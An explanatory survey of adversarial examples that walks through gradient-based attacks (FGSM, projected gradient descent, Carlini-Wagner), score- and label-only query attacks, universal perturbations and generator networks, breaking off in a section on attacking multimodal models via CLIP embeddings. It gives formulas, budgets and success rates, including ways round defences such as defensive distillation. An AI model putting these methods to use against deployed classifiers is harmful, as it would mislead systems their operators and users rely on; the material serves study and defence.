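# How AI systems find inputs that mislead other AI systems

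## What does it mean for one AI system to attack another?

Adversarial machine learning studies how people can deliberately make machine-learning models fail, and how to prevent it. One large branch concerns the inputs a model receives while in use. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built so that a model gets it wrong, such as a photograph with faint noise added, an email with a few extra words, or a road sign with stickers on it. When the model plays a game or steers a machine, the misleading input can be another player's odd behaviour. Other branches cover corrupting a model's training data and stealing the model itself.

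People rarely choose misleading inputs by hand. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, holds about 150,000 numbers, and an attacker has to decide how to change each one, so software does this work. Saying that one AI system attacks another is shorthand for a person setting the goal and an automated process, sometimes itself a trained model, finding an input that misleads the model under attack, called the target model.

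### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a classifier can label the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images. Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It combines them with its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to produce a probability for each of the ten digits, and it answers with the most probable digit.

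The loss is a single number that measures how badly that output fits the correct answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For a picture of a 3, the loss is about 0.01 if the classifier gives the label "3" a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if it gives that label a probability of 0.01.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that can be changed, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss goes down. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss goes up. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so an attacker who has a copy of the model can get the gradient for the pixels with little computation.

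*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple argument for why tiny changes to pixels matter. It considers a model that only multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel shifts by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect grows with the number of pixels, and images have a great many. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions to the total mostly cancel. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already measured this difference on MNIST. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but changes chosen against a particular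 model, roughly a sixteenth as large, reduced that model's accuracy to zero.

### The attacker's problem as a formula

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, f for the target model, L for the loss and δ for the change. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for some measure of size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, every pixel of x + δ must also stay within the legal range from 0 to 1.

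This version is an untargeted attack, since any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label t and minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* that an attacker can convert one kind into the other by changing the objective. Targeted attacks are usually harder because only one label counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on a classifier with a thousand labels can succeed with any of 999.

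Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an input that would make a model give it a chosen label. The model labelled every image in one set "ostrich", though each visibly showed something else. Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns* that this method is good for studying how sensitive a model is but poor for testing its security, because a real attacker who can change the input more will do so. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) explain in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, that an input that only just crosses the boundary between two labels stops working if the operator adjusts the threshold slightly. The attacker therefore does better to aim for an input that the model mislabels with high confidence.

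The changes an attacker is allowed to make depend on the type of input. Biggio and colleagues attacked systems that detected malicious PDF files by counting how often certain keywords appeared. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, but adding content is easy, so they allowed only additions and limited the number of keywords that could be added.

### Why a small number does not mean an invisible change

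For images, three measures of size are common. The first is the largest change to any pixel, written L∞; a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by 8 of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum. Euclidean length, written L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The third, L0, simply counts the pixels that differ. They can disagree completely about the same pair of changes, as a small calculation for a 28 by 28 image shows:

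| Measure | One pixel turned from black to white | All 784 pixels shifted by 1/28 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel (L∞) | 1 | about 0.036 |
| Euclidean length (L2) | 1 | 1 |
| Number of pixels changed (L0) | 1 | 784 |

By Euclidean length the two are equal. To the eye, one is a bright dot and the other a slight shift in tone.

None of these numbers measures how noticeable a change is to a person. With the same ε, a faint regular pattern may be invisible in a picture of foliage but visible against a clear sky. The kind of limit also affects how the result looks. Biggio and Roli describe attacks limited by L2 or L∞ as slightly blurring the whole image, while attacks that concentrate on a few pixels leave specks like grains of salt and pepper. They also warn that L2 values depend on image size, so a value from one dataset means little on another.

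Goodfellow and colleagues set ε, the most any pixel may change, to 0.007 for a photograph of a panda, which corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST they used 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Noise of that strength is easy to see. People can still read the digits, but a simple classifier got 99.9% of them wrong.

Attackers often don't need their changes to be invisible. A spammer needs the recipient to understand the offer, and extra words at the bottom of the message don't prevent that. The budget is best read as an approximation of a looser condition, that the altered input must still serve the attacker's purpose, and it is more accurate in some settings than in others.

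### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the target model's weights and compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses "black-box" in its traditional sense, for any attacker who can only observe outputs. Zhang and colleagues call such an attacker "gray-box" and reserve "black-box" for one who gets nothing from the target. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker knows what task the model performs and roughly what kind of data it was trained on, which holds under either definition.

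One of the two main options for an attacker without the weights is to submit inputs, called queries, and observe the answers. Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how much this helps in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. Using their best word lists, a spammer without any feedback had to add up to 150 words to get half of the currently blocked spam past a filter, but only 30 if the spammer could send test messages to the filter.

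The other way is to attack a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker controls, and hope the result also works on the target. When it does, the attack is said to transfer. Biggio and colleagues trained their surrogates on only 100 PDF files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, using the target's own answers as labels. Their basic attack worked almost as well with the surrogates as with full knowledge of the target.

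The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the target model errs as the attacker wanted, under a stated test of success. The rate means little without the target model, the attack budget, and whether the attack was targeted. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work in which malware altered by one automated attacker got past one detector 68.64% of the time and another 13.32% of the time. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting the model's accuracy against a growing budget instead of reporting a single figure. The curve can show that, of two models, the one that is more accurate on ordinary data loses accuracy faster under attack.

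### History: spam filters, then neural networks

The subject began with spam, about a decade before it reached image recognition. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated filtering as a game between filter and spammer, and computed the easiest set of changes that would turn a "spam" verdict into "legitimate". They assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic and dropped the assumption. An early case of one learning system being used to attack another also dates from 2004, and Graham-Cumming (2006) describes it in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* He sent a single user 10,000 spam messages padded with random words, each with a hidden remote image that showed whether it had arrived. He then trained a second learning filter on the words from the messages that got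 through, which gave him a short list of words that could get spam past the first filter. The attack was impractical, and blocking remote images was enough to stop it.

Those early targets were mostly linear models, which add up a weight for each word, and for some years it seemed plausible that more complicated models would be safer. As late as 2013, one team reported that its most aggressive attack on a nonlinear PDF detector had worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. Biggio and Roli attribute the low success rate to an attack that suited linear models but was too simple for nonlinear ones. That same year, Biggio and colleagues evaded nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient instead. Szegedy and colleagues independently arrived at much the same method while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They had expected that changing a network's answer would take a visible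 change to the object or its background, but found that tiny changes were enough. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single step along the signs of the gradient was often enough. One such step made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

### Four degrees of automation

All of these attacks used software to find the input, but they left different amounts of work to people. The attackers fall into four kinds, ordered here by how much work a person hands over to them, not by how often they succeed.

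A search program follows a procedure that a person designed, and it starts from scratch on each input. In one demonstration by Biggio and colleagues, the program adjusted the grey levels in an image of a 3 a little at a time, up to 500 times, until a classifier firmly classified it as a 7.

An attacker who uses a trained generator does most of the work in advance. The attacker trains a second network on many images, correcting it whenever its output fails to mislead the target. Training may take hours, but afterwards the network needs only one pass per image. Given a photograph of a cat, it produces noise that, when added to the photograph, makes the target answer "dog". Wiyatno and colleagues' 2019 catalogue of attacks already includes such networks, for example AdvGAN.

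Some targets choose actions, and against these an attacker can train an opponent. Imagine a Go program that plays only against one fixed rival and earns a reward only when it wins. It may learn to steer the game into strange positions that the rival misjudges, even if a competent amateur would handle them easily. The attacker never edits the rival's input, and all the influence passes through legal moves. (The malware attackers in the 2025 review also include agents trained by reward, but those agents edit files to get past a classifier, so they have no opponent in this sense.)

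The last kind is an AI agent that writes the attack program. A language model that can write and run code receives the target model, a description of its defence and a test of success. It drafts an attack, runs it, reads the results and revises the code. It produces a method, such as a new search program or a procedure for training a generator. The person only chooses the target and decides what counts as success.

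## How does a search program find an input that fools a model?

A search program changes the input, measures how the model's output changes, and uses the result to choose the next change. How much work this takes depends mostly on what the attacker can see. An attacker with the model's weights can compute a good direction of change for every pixel at once. An attacker without them has to infer these directions by querying the model, and published attacks have needed anywhere from a single query to a few million.

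### A linear example

Suppose a model takes 10,000 numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results to get a score. It answers "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" if it is below. One set of inputs has a score of +1, and an attacker may change each number by at most 0.02.

The attacker lowers the score most by decreasing each input by 0.02 where its weight is positive and increasing it by 0.02 where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 2, from +1 to −1, and the model's answer changes to "no".

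Suppose the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide which way to move each input. About half the moves lower the score and half raise it, so they mostly cancel. The number left uncancelled is typically about the square root of the total, which is 100 here, and those moves shift the score by about 0.02 in one direction or the other. The attacker would have to make the random moves fifty times as large for the typical shift to match the score's distance from zero, and half the time the shift would still go the wrong way.

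The well-chosen change therefore has a hundred times the effect of a random change of the same size. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is nearly 390 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains about 150,000 numbers. The attacker needs only the sign of each weight to choose this change. Most of the methods below find those signs, or approximate them, in models where they are harder to find.

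### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but close to a given image its gradient does the same job. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, keeps the signs of the gradient and discards the sizes:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of L(f(x), y) with respect to x)

The program changes every pixel by the full budget ε, increasing it where a higher value would raise the loss and decreasing it where a higher value would lower the loss. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a targeted attack, the program uses the loss for the chosen label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

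Against a linear classifier with two labels, no change within the budget does more damage than this step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a step of ε = 0.25 raised its error rate on test images from 1.6% to 99%. They also tested a deeper network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories. After a step of 0.1 on rescaled pixels, it got 87% of the images wrong, with an average probability of 97% on the wrong labels.

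Goodfellow and colleagues took such results as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly, but researchers still disagree about that. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined at their edges. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its altered version and found that it crossed many of these pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction does. This is evidence against the network being linear near the image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found evidence for near-linear behaviour. Along the line from an image to an adversarial example made with their own attack, the network's raw score for the wrong label changed almost in proportion to distance, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold if neighbouring pieces have similar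 slopes. Zhang and colleagues call the cause of adversarial examples an open question and note that the method is still widely used.

The method's weakness is that it takes only one step. It relies on the gradient, which describes the slope at the original image, and the slope can be very different a short distance away. Carlini and Wagner tested the method on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. When any wrong label would do, it worked on every image, with an average change of 0.004, about one of the 255 steps in a colour value. When they picked the wrong label at random, it worked on 2% of images, although they tried many step sizes for each.

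### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take smaller steps and compute the gradient again after each one. In the same test on Inception v3, an iterated version of the sign method reached a randomly chosen label on 99% of images. The usual form today is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool for testing defences. With α for the size of a step, the rule is:

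next x = clip(x + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x))

"Clip" is the projection in the name. It pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range.

One pixel shows how this goes. Say its value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, so the pixel has to stay between 92 and 108. The program first moves every pixel to a random place within its range, and this one lands on 97. It computes the gradient, finds that a higher value would raise the loss, and moves the pixel to 99. If the slope keeps its sign, the next steps take it to 101, 103, 105 and 107. A further step would reach 109, so the program clips it to 108. If the slope then changes sign because the other pixels have moved too, the pixel comes back down to 106. This kind of correction is what a single step can't make. (Under a limit on Euclidean length, the projection instead scales the whole change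 down until it fits.)

The random start matters because the loss, as a function of the pixels, has many separate peaks, and the program climbs whichever one is nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point affects the result by running the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher ones.

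The number of steps still matters, particularly against a network trained to resist attack, and a developer who tests with only one step will overestimate how robust a model is. Mądry and colleagues used a defence called adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it during training. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly. With a budget of 8 out of 255, the fast gradient sign method reduced this to 56.1%, seven steps of projected gradient descent to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. On handwritten digits, their network's accuracy was 95.6% against a one-step attack and 89.3% against an attack that took a hundred steps from each of twenty random starts.

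### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Projected gradient descent fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss within it. Carlini and Wagner fixed the outcome instead, a chosen wrong label t, and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. A program can't easily optimise that directly. The label stays the same over large regions and then changes abruptly, so checking it gives no hint of which way to go. They replaced the requirement with a penalty that shrinks gradually as the image approaches the goal:

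minimise (size of δ)² + c × penalty(x + δ)

penalty = the larger of (highest Z among the other labels − Z for label t) and −κ

Z stands for the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities in its last step. Suppose an image has logits of 9 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 2 for "fox", and the attacker wants "dog". The penalty is 9 − 6 = 3. It shrinks as the gap between "cat" and "dog" narrows, and reaches zero when they are level. If κ is zero, raising "dog" further doesn't lower the penalty. If the attacker sets κ to 5, the penalty keeps falling until "dog" leads by 5, so the model gives the wrong answer with confidence. This gives the attacker the safety margin that Biggio and colleagues had recommended.

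The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the program makes no progress from the original image. If it is too large, the first steps move towards the new label without keeping the change to the image small. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest c that still gave a successful attack by repeatedly narrowing the range. When comparing penalties, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value, although 1,000 steps were usually enough to get close to the final answer.

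Pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step can upset optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner avoided it with a substitution:

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is. The program can therefore search over w without restriction and always have a valid image. At the end, it rounds each value to one of the 256 that an image file can hold. Rounding can undo an attack that uses very small changes. If that happens, the program adjusts single pixels until the attack works again.

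Using logits made a large difference. Carlini and Wagner found that the slope of a penalty built from the ordinary loss was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial example, so no single c suits both. A defence called defensive distillation trained networks in a way that made their logits roughly a hundred times larger, which pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that a computer rounded the slope to zero. Earlier attacks then succeeded only 0.5% of the time, down from 95%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which used the logits, succeeded on every image.

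They built versions for all three measures of size, and the one described above limits Euclidean length. To change as few pixels as possible, the program runs that attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least, until the attack fails. To limit the largest change, it penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each round. Penalising only the single largest change works badly, because as the program shrinks that change, another grows to replace it. All three versions succeeded on every image in making Inception v3 output a randomly chosen label. The version that minimises the number of changed pixels altered 410 on average, under half a percent of the picture. No attack took more than a few minutes, although the Euclidean version was typically ten to a hundred times slower than earlier attacks.

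### When the attacker sees only scores

An operator can keep a model's weights private and still return a probability for each label. An attacker can use these probabilities to measure the gradient, which is how fast a label's probability changes as each pixel value changes. The obvious method is to query the model with one pixel value raised slightly, query it again with that value lowered slightly, and compare the results. For an image with 150,000 pixel values, this takes 300,000 queries to estimate one gradient, which is enough for one step of the search.

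Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. Their program draws a random direction u, which is a list of random numbers as long as the image, and makes two queries, one at x + σu and one at x − σu, where σ is a small step. Say the probability of the chosen label is 0.031 at the first point and 0.029 at the second. The direction leads slightly uphill, so the program adds u to a running total, weighted by the difference of 0.002. If the second probability had been higher, the program would have subtracted it. After n directions, the estimate of the gradient is:

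estimate = 1/(2nσ) × sum over all directions of [P(t at x + σu) − P(t at x − σu)] × u

The program then takes an ordinary projected gradient descent step using the signs of this estimate. With 50 directions, each step requires 100 queries, so a 100-step attack requires 10,000.

Fifty directions give a poor estimate for an image with so many pixels. In the linear example, with 10,000 inputs and 50 directions, the estimate has the right sign for about 53% of the inputs. Moving every input by 0.02 according to those signs would shift the score by about 0.11. Using the true signs would shift it by 2, while random signs would shift it by about 0.02, either up or down. Each step is thus only a little better than guessing, but it consistently moves the score the intended way, so the gains add up over many steps with fresh directions.

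Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3 with a budget of 0.05, about 13 of 255 steps, and a random label as the target. It succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. Earlier targeted attacks without access to the model's weights had needed millions of queries. In 2018, one commercial image filter charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so 11,550 queries would have cost about $22 at the lowest rate.

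Commercial services often don't return a full list of probabilities. For a service that shows scores only for its top few labels, Ilyas and colleagues started with a picture that already had the label they wanted. Their program alternates between making this picture more like the original and raising the wanted label's score, so that the label stays on the visible list. With only the top label and its score visible, the median number of queries rose to 49,624 and the success rate fell to 93.6%. They used this method for a targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, which at the time returned up to ten labels with scores that didn't add up to one.

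### Square Attack

A program can also search without slopes. In random search, it tries a change, keeps it if the score improves, and otherwise discards it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) showed that this crude procedure beats gradient estimation if the proposed changes are good.

When the limit is on how much each colour value can change, the program starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly shifts red, green and blue up or down by the full limit. Then it repeatedly picks a square at a random position, chooses a direction for each colour, and sets the change from the original image inside the square to the full limit in that direction. It queries the model once for each square and keeps the square if the gap between the correct label's score and the highest wrong label's score has narrowed. The attack succeeds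 when the gap drops below zero. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and on an image of 224 by 224 pixels they go from about 50 pixels wide to about 3 if the program uses all of its 10,000 queries.

Two features of this procedure account for most of its speed. First, it keeps every pixel at the edge of its permitted range, or as near as the pixel scale allows. The best change in the linear example lies there, and in practice successful attacks on networks tend to end up there too. Second, it changes square patches. Many image networks begin with filters that each look at a small square window, and for a given number of altered pixels, a square completely fills more of these windows than any other shape. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this by removing features. Against ResNet-50, another widely used ImageNet network, the attack needed 401 queries on average when it changed scattered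 pixels with independent random signs, but 73 when it changed squares with one direction per colour.

The same program failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and averaged 197 queries. For VGG-16, an older network, it failed on essentially none and averaged 31 queries. The median for VGG-16 was one query, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images. These attacks accepted any wrong label, which explains much of why they needed fewer queries than the 11,550 used by Ilyas and colleagues.

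Square Attack can also check the results of attacks that use the model's weights, because some defences make a model's gradients misleading and random search doesn't use gradients. Mądry and colleagues had trained their digit network to resist attacks that limit how much any pixel can change. Under that limit, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% reached by the best gradient-based attacks, which fits the group's conjecture. The group had also reported that the network resisted changes limited by Euclidean length, with quite good accuracy even at a length of 4.5, but projected gradient descent had made the network look more resistant than it was. At a length of 3, accuracy was still 12.7% after projected gradient descent from a hundred random starts, but 0.6% after one run of Square Attack.

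### When the attacker sees only the label

If the model returns only its final label, small changes to an ordinary image are uninformative because the label stays "cat" whichever one the program tries. A small change alters the label only at the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with one label from inputs with another.

Ilyas and colleagues worked around this with a substitute score. Their program adds random noise to many copies of an image that already has the wanted label and counts how many keep it. More copies keep the label when the image is further from the edge of that label's region, so the count can stand in for a probability in the procedure described earlier. But each score takes many queries, and each gradient needs many scores. The attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

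Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, stays at the boundary throughout. To make a model label a certain cat picture "dog", for instance, the program starts from a photograph that the model already labels "dog". It proposes a random sideways move plus a small move towards the cat picture, then queries the model once. If the label is still "dog", it accepts the move. Otherwise, it tries another. Over many rounds, the image moves along the boundary and looks more and more like the cat. The program doesn't use the results of earlier moves to choose a better direction for the next one, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) attributes the method's extremely inefficient use of queries to this.

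HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in 2019, spends queries on finding a direction. Each round has three stages.

The program first locates the boundary by bisection. It blends the dog and cat pictures equally and submits the result to the model. If the label is "dog", it tries a blend closer to the cat, and otherwise one closer to the dog. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries fix the boundary's position to about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures.

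At that point it estimates the slope of the boundary by making many small random moves and querying the model after each one. It multiplies each move by +1 if the answer is "dog" and by −1 if the answer is "cat". The average of the results points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the "dog" region. Losing the scores makes surprisingly little difference here. In the linear example, 100 yes-or-no answers collected exactly at the boundary give the right sign for about 53% of the inputs, the same as 50 pairs of exact scores, which also take 100 queries. Without the scores, though, the attacker can no longer start at the original picture.

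The program then steps along the estimated direction, away from the boundary, and bisects again between the new point and the cat picture. Stepping away lets it return to the boundary at a point closer to the cat picture. Suppose the boundary is a straight shoreline, the cat picture is 3 units inland, and the program is on the shore, 4 units from the point nearest the cat picture. The program is then 5 units from the cat picture. If it goes 3 units straight out to sea and then heads directly for the cat picture, it crosses the shore only 2 units from that nearest point, at a distance of 3.6 from the cat picture. Another round reduces the distance to about 3.2, and the least possible is 3.

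A network's boundary is curved, and estimating its direction well in an image with 150,000 numbers takes many queries. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) lists several approaches, including estimating the slope for coarse patterns instead of every pixel and reusing the results of earlier queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes a method that adds acceleration techniques and can also get its first guess at the direction from a surrogate model.

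Ray search is one of the label-only attacks that don't estimate the boundary's slope. It picks a direction from the original image, measures the distance to the boundary in that direction, and then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. One version, RayS, considers only directions in which every pixel moves by the same amount, up or down, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. It starts with all pluses, flips the whole list, then each half, then each quarter and so on, and keeps any flip that shortens the distance.

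RayS works well when any wrong label will do. When the goal is a particular label, most directions never reach that label's region, so there is no distance to shorten. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the first direction from a picture of the wanted class. The program subtracts the original image from that picture and keeps only the sign of each difference. On ImageNet, such directions led to the wanted label 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions taken from pictures of other classes. The program tests each direction with one query. If the test fails, it rotates, crops or recolours the picture, or adds noise to it, and tries again. Once a direction works, the program switches to ray search.

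Yuan and colleagues compared their method, GuidedRay, with five older ones, giving each up to 5,000 queries to make the model output a randomly chosen label. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255), GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images and HopSkipJump on 51.8%. On ImageNet the rates were 40.2% and 35.5%, and RayS never succeeded. With 30 pictures of the target class instead of one, GuidedRay's rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4%. The comparison leaves out CGBA-H, one of two related methods that *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* had described as the state of the art a year earlier.

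### How the methods compare

The table gives one published result for each method except Boundary Attack, which it only describes. An attacker who has the target model's weights can compute gradients on their own machine and doesn't need to query the target.

| Method | What the attacker must see | Work per image | Published success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Weights | One gradient | Carlini and Wagner, 2016: 100% for any wrong label, 2% for a chosen one, Inception v3 |
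| Projected gradient descent | Weights | One gradient per step, here 20 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017: accuracy down from 87.3% to 45.8%, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Weights | Thousands of gradients | Carlini and Wagner, 2016: 100% for a chosen label, Inception v3 |
| Gradient estimation | Scores | Median 11,550 queries | Ilyas and colleagues, 2018: 99.2% for a chosen label, Inception v3, ε = 0.05 |
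| Square Attack | Scores | Average 73 queries | Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2019: close to 100% for any wrong label, ResNet-50, ε = 0.05 |
| Boundary Attack | Final label | Many more queries than later label-only attacks | Has the wrong label from the start; queries go into shrinking the change |
| HopSkipJump | Final label | Up to 5,000 queries | Yuan and colleagues, 2026: 35.5% for a chosen label, DenseNet-121 (ImageNet), ε = 0.2 |
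| GuidedRay | Final label | Up to 5,000 queries | Yuan and colleagues, 2026: 40.2% for a chosen label, DenseNet-121 (ImageNet), ε = 0.2 |

The number of queries reported for label-only attacks fell from 2.7 million in 2018 to 5,000 in 2026, but only part of that drop reflects better attacks, because the later tests were also easier. On ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 0.2, or 51 of 255 steps, which is four times the limit used by Ilyas and colleagues and enough for a person to notice. Yuan and colleagues also succeeded less than half as often. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence of progress because its limit was much smaller, though it concerns tiny pictures and only ten labels.

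The newest ImageNet test targeted DenseNet-121, a network design from 2016, so the 2026 figures describe recent attacks on an old, undefended model. The attacks did far worse against a CIFAR-10 network defended by adversarial training, where GuidedRay's success rate after 5,000 queries fell from 81.0% to 5.7% and HopSkipJump's fell from 51.8% to 1.2%. An operator who monitors queries may also notice thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account.

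## Can a network be trained to produce misleading inputs?

An attacker can train a second network, called a generator, to output the change that makes a picture mislead the target network. Once trained, the generator needs only one pass per picture, whereas a search program may take thousands of steps on one picture and then has to start again for the next.

### The training objective

Write G for the generator and G(x) for the change it makes to image x. For a targeted attack, training looks for the weights of G that

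minimise the average of L(f(x + G(x)), t) over the training images, with no value in G(x) further from zero than ε

Here f is the target model or a surrogate, t is the wanted label and L is the loss. For an untargeted attack, training maximises the loss for the correct label y instead. The formula is close to the one for a search, but training adjusts the weights of G, which must work for every image, rather than the pixels of a single change δ.

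Attackers often design the generator so that it can't change any colour value by more than the allowed amount, ε. Its last layer computes a raw number for each colour value, tanh squeezes that number into the range from −1 to 1, and the program multiplies the result by ε.

Suppose each pixel may change by at most 8 of 255 steps, the wanted label is "dog", and the generator's raw number for one pixel of a cat picture is 0.5. Tanh turns this into 0.46, which is multiplied by 8 to raise the pixel by 3.7 steps. The program adds the changes for all the pixels to the picture, runs the result through f and computes the loss for "dog". Backpropagation then shows that raising this pixel further would lower the loss. A search program would now raise the pixel itself, but in training, backpropagation continues through the tanh into G, and each of G's weights moves slightly in the direction that would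 have made the raw number larger. The weights of f stay fixed. Each step averages over a batch of images, which favours adjustments that help on many images, so the generator learns a rule that also works on new pictures.

Training requires gradients through f, so an attacker without the target's weights must train on a surrogate. After training, the attacker no longer needs f.

### Universal perturbations and the first generators

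The simplest generator would ignore its input and always return the same change. Such a change is called a universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads a model on most images when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that these exist for image classifiers, and found them without training a network. Their program starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of images. For each image whose label the pattern doesn't already change, it searches for the smallest extra change that would do so, adds this to the pattern, and trims the pattern back to the budget. It repeats the pass until the pattern works on enough of the images.

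With 10,000 training images and a limit of 10 of 255 steps, the patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. For a network called GoogLeNet, a pattern trained on only 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, still changed over 30% of the new labels. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that changing half of them takes around 2,000 images. The networks mostly gave the altered images one of a few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would help explain how one pattern can work on so many images.

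The attacker doesn't choose those labels. According to *CD-UAP* (2020), this lack of control is the main limitation of universal perturbations, and their main advantage is that they can be prepared in advance.

Adversarial transformation networks, which Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer introduced in 2017, are generators that take an image and return an altered version meant to mislead a target network. Their training loss has one term for staying close to the original image and another for getting the wanted answer from the target. AdvGAN, which Chaowei Xiao and colleagues published in 2018, adds a third network, a discriminator, which learns to tell altered images from real ones. The generator has to mislead both the target and the discriminator, which pushes it towards changes that look natural.

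These generators learned to attack classifiers that have a fixed list of labels. A multimodal model can describe a picture in any words, and an attacker may want it to mistake the picture for something that no label covers.

### AnyAttack: any picture as the goal

*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) replaced the label with a goal image. The target model should respond to the misleading input as if it were this image. The surrogate was the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. The encoder converts a picture into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists.

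Take a beach as the goal image. The program computes the beach's embedding, and the generator turns these 512 numbers into noise. The program adds the noise to an unrelated picture, such as a bus, and computes the embedding of the noisy bus. Training rewards the generator when this embedding is close to that of the beach and far from those of the other goal images in the batch. With s(i, j) for the similarity between goal image i and the picture carrying the noise for goal j, the loss for goal i is:

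loss = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) ÷ sum over all j of exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

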